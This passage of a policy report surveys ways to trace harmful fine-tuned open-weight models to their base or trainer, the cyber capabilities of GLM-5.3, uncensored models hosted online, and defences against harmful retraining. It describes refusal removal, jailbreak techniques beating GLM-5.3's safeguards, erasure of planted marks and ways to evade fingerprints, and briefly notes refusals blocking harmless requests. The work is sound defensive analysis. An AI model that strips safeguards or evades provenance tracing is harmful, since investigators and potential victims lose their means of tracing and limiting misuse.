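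Since all descendants of a base score close to 1, this score doesn't distinguish one customer's model from another's. A second, more sensitive measure in the study compares the 256 strongest directions of each matrix in the two models and scores how well the worst-matched ones still line up. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against its original after fine-tuning on 5,200 public examples, and 0.889 after 52,000. Alibaba's own further training of Qwen3-4B lowered the score to about 0.2.

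An investigator might use this score to estimate how heavily someone had retrained a model. But compressing Qwen2.5-7B to four bits lowered the score to 0.357 without any training, so a low score for a compressed copy may be weak evidence of heavy retraining.

### Comparing how models react to harmful requests

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, build a fingerprint from the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal. They run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model and record its activations at the end of each prompt. In each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then scale the resulting vectors to the same length and average them over the middle layers. The method requires access to the model's internals, although the fingerprint concerns behaviour.

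The method compares two fingerprints by the angle between them, scoring identical directions 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Independently trained models averaged within 0.01 of zero. Compressed copies scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their base, models with adapters 0.80 to 0.96, other fine-tuned models 0.68 to 0.93, and merged models 0.67 to 0.79. In a larger test, the method picked the correct family out of six for all 76 derivatives.

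None of those 76 models had been pruned (had some weights removed) or distilled, and these changes weaken the fingerprint considerably. A pruned Llama scored about 0.3 against other descendants of the same base. The family test used a shorter, hashed version of the fingerprint, on which the pruned model scored between 0.08 and 0.16. The researchers suggest treating any model that scores below 0.2 as unknown, so they might not have identified the pruned model as a Llama with this test.

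The result most relevant to misuse comes from just two models with deliberately weakened refusals. Their similarity to the base model fell to about 0.5, still far above the scores of unrelated models. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could reveal tampering. The drop alone would be weak evidence of tampering, though, since a distilled Llama that had not been tampered with scored 0.53 to 0.63 against most of its relatives.

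### Comparing answers

#### TokenPrint and the problem of shared data

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by their next-token predictions. For each of 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of France is", it lists the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely to come next. The similarity of two models' lists is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists that share ten tokens therefore score 10/30, or 0.33. The final score is the average over all the prompts.

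The main results use predictions read from a layer near the end of the model, which requires access to the weights. The test works slightly better on the model's final predictions, and nearly as well with only the top five tokens. An outsider could therefore use it on a service that shows ranked token predictions, but not on a chatbot that shows only text.

The researchers tested 32 open-weight models with documented relationships. The corrected score subtracts the overlap between two models' lists for different prompts. That overlap comes mostly from shared vocabulary and very common tokens.

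| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| A base and a model fine-tuned from it | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, mostly different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models trained independently on identical data scored higher than models that shared a base. Raw scores of 0.48, 0.39 and 0.22 correspond to about 13, 11 and 7 shared tokens out of 20. The correction removes most of the difference between the top two rows, but the independently trained models still look at least as closely related as those that share a base, so a high score alone can't establish descent.

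The 0.39 averages only three scores, 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29, all for descendants that DeepSeek had heavily retrained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 0.81. Removing refusals can take very little training, so a model stripped of them might well stay closer to its base than the DeepSeek models did, but the study didn't test any such models.

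The shared-data effect seems to be real, although the top row also has only three pairs, all from Pythia, a research series that uses the same text for every size of model. The effect also appeared in models that other organisations had trained on the same public collection of text, including one series with a different vocabulary. That series had a corrected score of 0.35 against Pythia, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. The similarity arises early in training, before the models have learned many facts. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25, although the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of factual prompts.

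TokenPrint is better at producing a shortlist than at picking out the true base. For each of five DeepSeek models, the researchers ranked 33 possible relatives. The true base ranked first once and second the other four times. When they removed it from the list, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. Some model will always rank first, so an investigator who has left out the true base could easily identify the wrong one. Wu and colleagues say that the method shouldn't be used as proof on its own.

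#### Stemma and inherited mistakes

Scholars work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which partly by looking for shared errors. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The test needs only text answers from the suspect model, so it could work on a criminal chatbot. It also needs the base model's numerical scores for each possible answer, which the developer has and anyone can compute for an open-weight model.

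The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions, selected from 3,000 candidates, that the base model gets wrong. It relies on wrong answers because unrelated models often agree on the right ones. The base model must choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and prefer it by a clear margin. An unrelated model must rarely make the same mistake. The investigator then asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders and counts how often it repeats the base model's mistake.

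In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its base on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model matched on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so selecting the questions made the related model much easier to tell apart from the unrelated one.

Stemma had an AUROC of 0.967 across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. It recognised 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, while the best of four other methods recognised 19.4%. That comparison somewhat overstates Stemma's advantage, because the other methods did badly when the base and suspect models received their questions in different formats. With matching formats, one of them had a higher AUROC than Stemma, 0.988 against 0.965, though it recognised fewer related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

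Stemma also still worked when the researchers changed the model's standing instructions, gave it a role to play or let it look up documents. This is encouraging because operators of criminal chatbots often add their own instructions. Stemma could provide firmer evidence in cases such as the service that Sophos suspected, with low confidence, of running on Qwen.

A match would still point only to a group of related models, because the study counts two models as related if they belong to the same family tree, even if neither descends from the other. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the method on suspect models altered to evade it. The method also requires the suspect model to answer multiple-choice questions reliably, which a heavily damaged model may not do.

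### What image models add

Image generators are a useful test of how much change a fingerprint can survive. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced LineagePrint, which needs only a set of images from the suspect generator. An existing detector of AI-generated images converts each image into a list of numbers. LineagePrint keeps the combinations of numbers that best separate known generators, then averages them over the set to make a fingerprint.

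The main result is an AUROC of 0.89, on 29 unseen models, for detecting that a set of eight images came from a generator outside a register of 12. This is a different task from finding a model's parent. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, given one randomly chosen set from an unseen generator and one from a registered generator, the method gives the unseen set the higher "unfamiliar" score 89% of the time. With single images, the AUROC falls to 0.63.

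AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how often the method would be wrong at the one an investigator uses. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the method flagged 66% of the sets from unseen generators and wrongly flagged 2% of those from registered ones. That false positive rate depended on calibrating the method with images that had gone through the same processing as the images being tested, such as compression by a website. Calibrating with unprocessed images raised it to 35%. An investigator who finds images on social media would therefore need to know roughly what the site had done to them.

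In a separate test of descent, LineagePrint matched 551 of 576 sets from lightly modified descendants and merges to the correct base model, but only one of 360 sets from models heavily retrained in a new visual style. In other tests, replacing one component of a generator or changing its image size was enough to change which family it was matched to.

The style results don't apply directly to text, but they agree with the tests on language models. Light changes usually leave a fingerprint intact, but heavy retraining, pruning or distillation may damage it. This is moderately encouraging for tracing stripped models, as long as whoever stripped them changed little else.

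### What a provable provenance set guarantees

A model may have several ancestors, and testing every candidate separately produces false matches, as in the example with 50 bases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that addresses both problems. It returns a set of likely ancestors and has a mathematical guarantee.

The investigator first measures how far each candidate is from the suspect, for example by how often the two models predict different next tokens. The investigator then tests the assumption that all the candidates are equally far away by repeatedly shuffling the distances among them and counting how often a shuffle produces one as unusually close as the closest real candidate. If this happens in no more than a share α of the shuffles, the closest candidate joins the set of likely ancestors. The investigator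 repeats the test on the remaining candidates until none stands out.

If M* is the set of true ancestors among the candidates and M̂ is the set the method returns, the guarantee is

Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, the returned set should contain every true ancestor on the candidate list at least 95% of the time. This holds in the limit as the number of prompts and shuffles grows, and it assumes that the investigator samples the prompts independently. The method can't identify a base model that isn't on the list.

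The most important assumption is the proof's definition of the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. Under that definition, an independently trained model would count as an ancestor if it happened to be closest, and a real grandparent would not count if the parent were closer. TokenPrint's results suggest that the first error could occur with models trained on the same data. The guarantee therefore covers only finding the nearest models, and whether they are ancestors depends on the measure of distance.

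It also doesn't limit how many unrelated models end up in the set. The researchers prove that the method's probability of finding exactly the right set approaches 1 as prompts are added, but only if every true ancestor is closer than every other candidate by a clear margin.

The method returned small sets in tests on a benchmark of 455 models with up to about three billion weights each. When a list of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, it found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. That result took about 100,000 prompts per model, and coverage sometimes fell below the target with far fewer. The operator of a criminal chatbot might notice 100,000 prompts arriving.

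### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, usually by training it to give a particular strange answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the question can then test a suspect model through an ordinary chat window. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answer by chance, so shared training data is much less likely to cause a false match.

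Xu and Sheng compared two methods that plant a mark in a model, which should make it give a secret answer, with three that examine a model's internals. They used 48 modified models from six families. The planted marks produced the secret answer in 52.1% and 58.3% of cases, while all three internal methods identified the right base model every time. Xu and Sheng were promoting one of the internal methods, and the two kinds of method perform somewhat different tasks. Still, the results suggest that ordinary modifications can remove a planted mark quite often, so a missing mark is weak evidence about where a model came from.

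Merging can dilute a mark, and Xu and Sheng describe published work showing that someone can deliberately erase one through further training. They also describe efforts to make marks survive merging and to prevent forgery, in which someone plants a mark in another developer's model and then claims to have made the model. One of the two methods they tested guards against forgery by linking the secret questions and answers cryptographically.

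A developer has to plant a mark before releasing a model, because the developer can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Every copy of an open-weight release normally carries the same mark.

### From the base model to the trainer

All these methods identify a base model, or a group of related models, rather than the person who fine-tuned it, because a lineage test looks for features that survive further training. A harmful model shares those features with every other descendant of its base, and a good test ignores what the trainer changed. In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, 28 models derived from a single small Qwen model, and those were only the popular ones with documented origins.

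To reach the trainer, an investigator needs something that differs between one customer or training job and another.

#### A different mark for each customer

A hosted fine-tuning service that lets customers download their models could put a different mark in each one. If a harmful copy appeared later, the mark would identify the customer's account, and the account and payment records might identify a person. This would help services that have training records but never see how customers use the models they download.

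The mark would have to be long enough to keep the service from accusing the wrong customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 100,000 customers and each mark is a pattern of answers to secret yes-or-no questions. Seventeen questions give 131,072 patterns, enough for each customer to have a different one, but a model that answered at random would match some customer about 76% of the time. With 40 questions, the chance of such a match is about one in 11 million. Later training may change some answers, so the service might accept up to four mismatches, but that would raise the chance of a false match to about 0.9%.

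Xu and Sheng mention a technique for embedding tens of thousands of distinct marks in a model, so the number of marks a model can hold may not be the main obstacle. Their own comparison tested marks that identify a base model, so it doesn't show how well a customer's mark would survive. Customers might also discover the marks by comparing their copies.

A service that kept its customers' trained weights might be able to trace a suspect model to a training job without having planted a marker in it. It could subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and compare the difference with the change each stored job made. Jobs that trained only adapters would need little storage. The lineage studies compare whole models and didn't test this method, but Chen, Shang and Liu's second measure suggests that different training jobs leave measurably different changes.

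These methods don't work for a model trained at home from a public file. A model library could give every account a differently marked copy, but the mark would identify whoever downloaded the file, who may have passed it on.

#### Signed training records

A hosted service could also digitally sign a record of each job. The record would contain the usual job details and a hash of the finished file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The signature would show that the service issued the record and that nobody had altered it since. An investigator who found an exact copy of the model could match its hash to the record of the job that produced it.

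Compressing the model would change the hash, so the record would also need a fingerprint that survives compression. Xu and Sheng propose something close to this, in which a developer would publish a shortened fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof that it came from particular weights, without revealing the weights. They tested the shortened fingerprints but describe the proof system as theoretical and expect it to be difficult to apply to large models. The lineage studies don't test signed job records.

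A signature would be most useful for settling disputes about what a service had trained. It would do little to identify someone who trained a model privately, because that person has no reason to sign it.

#### Traces of the training data

The trainer's data may leave traces in the model. TokenPrint shows this for pretraining data, but the models it tested shared an entire pretraining collection. A fine-tuning job may use only a few dozen examples, so a test that detects shared pretraining data won't necessarily detect shared fine-tuning data. The detector by Bao and colleagues, described earlier, is more relevant because it recognises harmful fine-tuning from the change in the weights, but it identifies the kind of data and not who supplied it.

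Wu and colleagues also mention membership tests, which check whether particular examples were in a model's training data. If police found a training file on a suspect's computer, a membership test might link it to the harmful model. The link would be strongest if the file contained material that nobody else had, and weak if it was a public dataset that thousands of people had downloaded.

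## Open-weight models, where no provider sees the training

A lineage test can show which open-weight model a harmful one came from, but the developer of that base model usually knows nothing about the retraining. Hosted services can screen files, audit jobs and keep logs because the work happens on their own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do any of this when people run the model themselves.

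Data screening, account bans and monitoring work only when people have to go through the provider. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Anthropic automatically screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, but nobody can do either with a downloaded model. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if it takes down its own download page.

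*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers who release a model's weights also lose the chance to improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded. If someone finds a new way past a closed model's filters, the provider can fix them for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, and anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it.

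Companies that host models or rent out hardware still have some control. A hosting site can remove a model, and most people would have to rent the data-centre hardware that the largest models need.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much these losses matter depends on what the best open-weight models can do. AISI has measured how well they can hack, and so has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

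AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst and others requiring more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai, makes the same kind of comparison with different tests.

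| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Less than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US, hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
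| GLM-5.2 | US, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

The gap seems to be narrowing, since AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

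A four-month gap can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, scores how far a model gets towards a working attack when given a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier and released only to selected organisations, earned 57.2%. CAISI later scored Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, at 32%. These scores help correct the impression given by evaluations that Axios reported in June, in which GLM-5.2 looked about as good as leading US models on certain security tasks.

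CAISI's capability tests also understate how useful an open-weight model is to a criminal, because they ran the US models without their outer safeguards, which the public can't switch off. In a separate test with safeguards on, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Someone without special permission must therefore choose between a weaker model that will help and a stronger one that may refuse partway through a task.

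The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws and judged it capable enough to need further testing and stronger controls before release. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks.

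Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence places almost no conditions on use and, unlike Thinking Machines Lab's terms, doesn't forbid people to remove the model's refusals.

The delay probably did some good, because a flaw that a partner fixed in those two weeks stays fixed for everyone who installs the update. But two weeks is short compared with the nearly five months that defenders with access to Mythos Preview had before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the refusals was less durable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) notes that people had posted modified versions within days of the release. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

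#### What Anthropic tested

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. The team tested the model on two benchmarks and in some longer sessions with its own researchers, all in isolated environments. Vonk gives the results.

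| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The ExploitBench difference could be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. That reading is plausible, but it depends on very few successes. If GLM-5.3 and one of the other models were equally good, tried each task once, and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time.

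In one of the longer sessions, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a private copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing at Z.ai's prices. The people running these sessions were experts who knew where to direct the model, so an amateur might have got much less from it.

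Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk explains that some of the techniques need access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, so they would have failed against Claude however well Anthropic had trained it to refuse. The comparison therefore measures the effect of publishing the weights as well as the quality of Z.ai's safety training.

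#### CAISI's assessment and Anthropic's interest

CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier. According to Vonk, CAISI called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best US score was 100%. On another exploit test, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US score was 44.4%.

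These figures differ from Anthropic's near tie because the two organisations used different scoring methods and comparison models. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted complete exploits over all attempts. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, while CAISI compared it with the best model available. A model that in late August roughly equals the April leader is four to five months behind, so the two assessments largely agree.

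Anthropic had a commercial reason for its emphasis. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic ends the study by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, thinks the concern can be both genuine and convenient. He also points out that Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and doesn't mention the two-week delay.

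The finding about capability doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, however, because Irregular, an AI security research firm, ran a separate test. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Completing a scenario once is a low bar, though it may be enough for an attacker.

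### Has GLM-5.3 caused serious harm?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks many people exaggerated the danger. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He regarded GLM-5.3 as the first open-weight model with similar ability. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He considered the expectation that open-weight models would cripple essential computer systems a falsifiable prediction.

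A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed soon afterwards. Lambert (2026) returned to the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, though he admitted he was nervous and not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

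Lambert's best argument is that committing a crime takes more than a working exploit. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, which supports Anthropic's findings about the model's skill. But as Lambert points out, a criminal would also have to set up such a site, bring victims to it, and profit before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw.

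The lack of public cases is weaker support for his view, because when a model runs on private machines, no provider has logs to search. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators can identify the model behind one attack in 20. If GLM-5.3 had been used in ten serious attacks, there would still be a 60% chance that nobody had publicly linked any of them to it. A very large wave of attacks would show up in the number of incidents even if nobody could identify the model, so Lambert's evidence does count against the most extreme predictions.

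The October disclosures are also inconclusive. A disclosed vulnerability is one that somebody reported, often a defender, and closed models find vulnerabilities too. Anthropic's restricted programme alone had found more than 10,000.

Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents. The researchers announced the finding in the week that Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, before the model's weights were public. The finding is therefore evidence that attackers use open-source tools, but not that they used GLM-5.3.

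### Stripped models and the sites that host them

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already retrained. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face removed one model whose description promoted it for cyberattacks, but many similar models were still available in November.

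Counting by tag misses stripped models that their uploaders didn't label, and it treats each copy of a model as a separate one. Most of the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' survey were compressed copies, so the number of distinct stripped models is probably much smaller than 6,500. Many of them may also be too weak to help with a serious attack.

#### The host's rule and the problem of purpose

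Hugging Face's content policy has explicit prohibitions, and Stokel-Walker questions how well the company applies them to uncensored models. A single removal is weak evidence, but it suggests that the company removes models that uploaders openly offer for attacks and otherwise leaves models without safeguards online.

A rule based on advertised purpose is simple to apply and spares researchers who publish for legitimate reasons. But an uploader can easily evade it by deleting the word "attack" from the description, without changing the model's weights. The file that a security company uses to test its client's network may be identical to the one a thief uses. The host can also learn little from the uploader's purpose about the thousands of people who later download the model.

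The host could instead judge models by what they can do. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network with each of 6,500 models would cost about $3 million at GLM-5.2's price, and much less in practice because most of the models are smaller. Lineage tests could group the copies by base model so that the host tested each base only once. But a capability rule would have to treat Z.ai's original GLM-5.3 much like the copies stripped of its refusals, because their skills are nearly the same. A host that removed only the copies would be relying on the original's refusals, which a competent user can remove anyway.

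#### The case for stripped models

Security testers have the clearest need for a model that doesn't refuse, because much of their work looks like an attack. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach it had suffered involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards kept leading US models from helping. But the company used the ordinary GLM-5.2, so the episode supports access to open-weight models more directly than it supports access to models with their safeguards removed.

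Researchers need models with their refusals removed to find out how dangerous a release could become. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and tested only whether prompts could get past them. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Measuring the upper end requires testing a copy with the refusals removed, but a research group can do this without publishing the copy.

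Some users object to a company deciding which questions an adult may ask. Refusals sometimes block harmless requests, and a person who runs a model at home to write crime fiction harms nobody by removing them. The complaint about such refusals is reasonable, but it is a weaker reason to offer the public a model that will also help with malware.

#### The case against

Published models with their refusals removed mainly help people who couldn't have removed the refusals themselves. If a host deletes these models, a skilled group loses little, but a less capable offender may give up or settle for a worse one. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that these models were "certainly problematic", and he has warned that frontier capability is now available to anyone regardless of intent. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks that use such models,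 so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

Removing an uncensored model from one site has limited effect because such models often spread to other platforms. Removal also makes attribution harder if it pushes uploaders towards sites that keep fewer records, because the upload account may be the only link between a stripped model and its maker. A host could reduce this problem by keeping the account details and a copy of the file after taking the model down.

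Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, recently moved to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to produce more open models, and people need chips to run them. Nvidia has the money to examine what Hugging Face's library contains, but also a commercial reason to keep the library large.

### Defences a developer can add before release

If hosts can't reliably stop the spread of copies stripped of their safeguards, a developer might try to make the original model harder to misuse. The developer has to finish that work before publishing the weights.

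#### Weights that resist retraining

Several research groups train models in ways meant to make later harmful fine-tuning fail. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed 15 such defences in May and found two main strategies. The first is to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The second is to let it learn, but make the training wreck its general ability so that the result is useless to the attacker.

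Many of the defences use one of two formulas. Let θ be the model's weights and L(θ) its loss on refusing harmful requests and doing ordinary tasks well. Some defences choose θ to minimise

max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ in a set Δ

so that the model still behaves well after the worst change in that set. Others simulate an attack during training and minimise

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, R is a penalty and λ sets how much it counts. To block harmful learning, the developer makes R large when the attacked model has become harmful. To make the model destroy itself, the developer makes R large when the attacked model still works well on ordinary tasks.

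Both formulas rely on a guess about how far the attacker will go. The set Δ includes only changes up to some size, and the simulated attack lasts a limited number of steps. After release, an attacker can exceed either limit. Longer training by the developer doesn't solve this, because the attacker decides how much training to do after seeing the finished model.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four small open-weight models, then retrained each defended model on harmful data under three settings, for a total of 72 runs. They deliberately kept the attack simple and didn't adapt it to any defence. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after retraining than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

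Some defences did better than that average suggests. One kept harmful answers low throughout on one of the four models, but not on the others. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which is partly what a self-destructing defence is meant to do. Still, the researchers conclude that most of the defences delay retraining rather than prevent it.

Defences that slow training are more useful on a hosted service, where the provider can limit how long a customer trains. If a defence doubles the time needed, someone training at home can still finish by paying a larger electricity or rental bill. Some defences also rely on the provider's control over training. Antibody, mentioned earlier, has one stage that the developer completes before release and another that adjusts the customer's training as it runs. Only the first stage can protect a downloaded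 model.

#### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also leave a dangerous subject out of the training data. This should be more durable than teaching the model to refuse, because restoring missing knowledge takes much more work than removing refusals.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The removal cut the model's gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

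The effect was probably small in part because hacking depends so heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and find the mistake that makes it crash already has much of the skill needed to find a mistake that lets an intruder in. A developer can't leave programming out without ruining the product. The method might work better for a subject that depends on specialised facts few other tasks require, such as parts of weapons chemistry, but Moonshot's result doesn't show whether it would.

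The removal doesn't seem to have weakened the model much in other areas. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, described its early reception as mixed despite "incredible benchmarks", but that may be unrelated to the missing material. Z.ai, by contrast, had trained GLM-5.3 to be better at the same kind of task. A developer's choice of what to teach a model may therefore matter more than any protection it adds afterwards.

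### Should developers publish the weights at all?

Because the available defences are partial, the developer's last firm control over a model is the decision whether to publish its weights. Newsroom America describes a dispute between Huang, who favours openness, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who urges caution. Each runs a company that would benefit if his view prevailed, so their arguments deserve more attention than the positions they take.

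Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from holding all the power that AI confers. AISI lists more practical benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, and no provider can later change or withdraw it. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers, by contrast, are losing their tuned models in stages. Outside researchers also need the weights for some safety work. Much of what is known about how refusals work, including the results of experiments on their internal directions, came from studying open-weight models.

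Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. The opinion piece *when guardrails go wrong* cites Hugging Face's breach as an example and accuses closed-model companies of lobbying against cheaper rivals. Z.ai said it was offering an "open shield" and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, but think its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

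Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends largely on timing. If defenders get a powerful model months before everyone else, they can repair many flaws before attackers can look for them with similar tools. OpenAI and Anthropic aim for this by giving their strongest hacking models only to vetted organisations. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which is roughly how long such a programme has before an open-weight model catches up. A four-month head start is of little benefit to a small water company that updates its software once a year.

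Uren (2026) thinks it is too late to keep these abilities away from malicious users, as he writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies agree. His argument is convincing for abilities that GLM-5.3 already has, because withholding another model of the same strength would deny attackers very little. It doesn't follow that developers should publish stronger models, since nobody has yet released weights with those abilities.

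Hacking may also be a poor guide to other dangers. A software company can send a fix for a flaw to millions of computers, but there is no comparable way to protect people against a new disease. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, although it didn't check whether the answers were correct. Even if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3 and computer security, that would be little reason to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

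## Identity and purpose checks on customers

A company that trains models for customers can choose whom it serves, unlike a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download. Banks have had to screen their customers for decades, using know-your-customer (KYC) checks. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how AI companies could adapt these checks to keep dangerous capabilities away from people likely to misuse them.

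### What banks do, step by step

When a company opens an account, the bank first identifies the customer by asking for a name, an address and perhaps a registration number. It then verifies the answers against something the customer doesn't control, such as a passport or a company register. A fine-tuning service that skipped verification would record whatever names people typed in for each job. Verification gives investigators a name they can investigate, and it probably deters some people who would have uploaded a harmful file under a false name.

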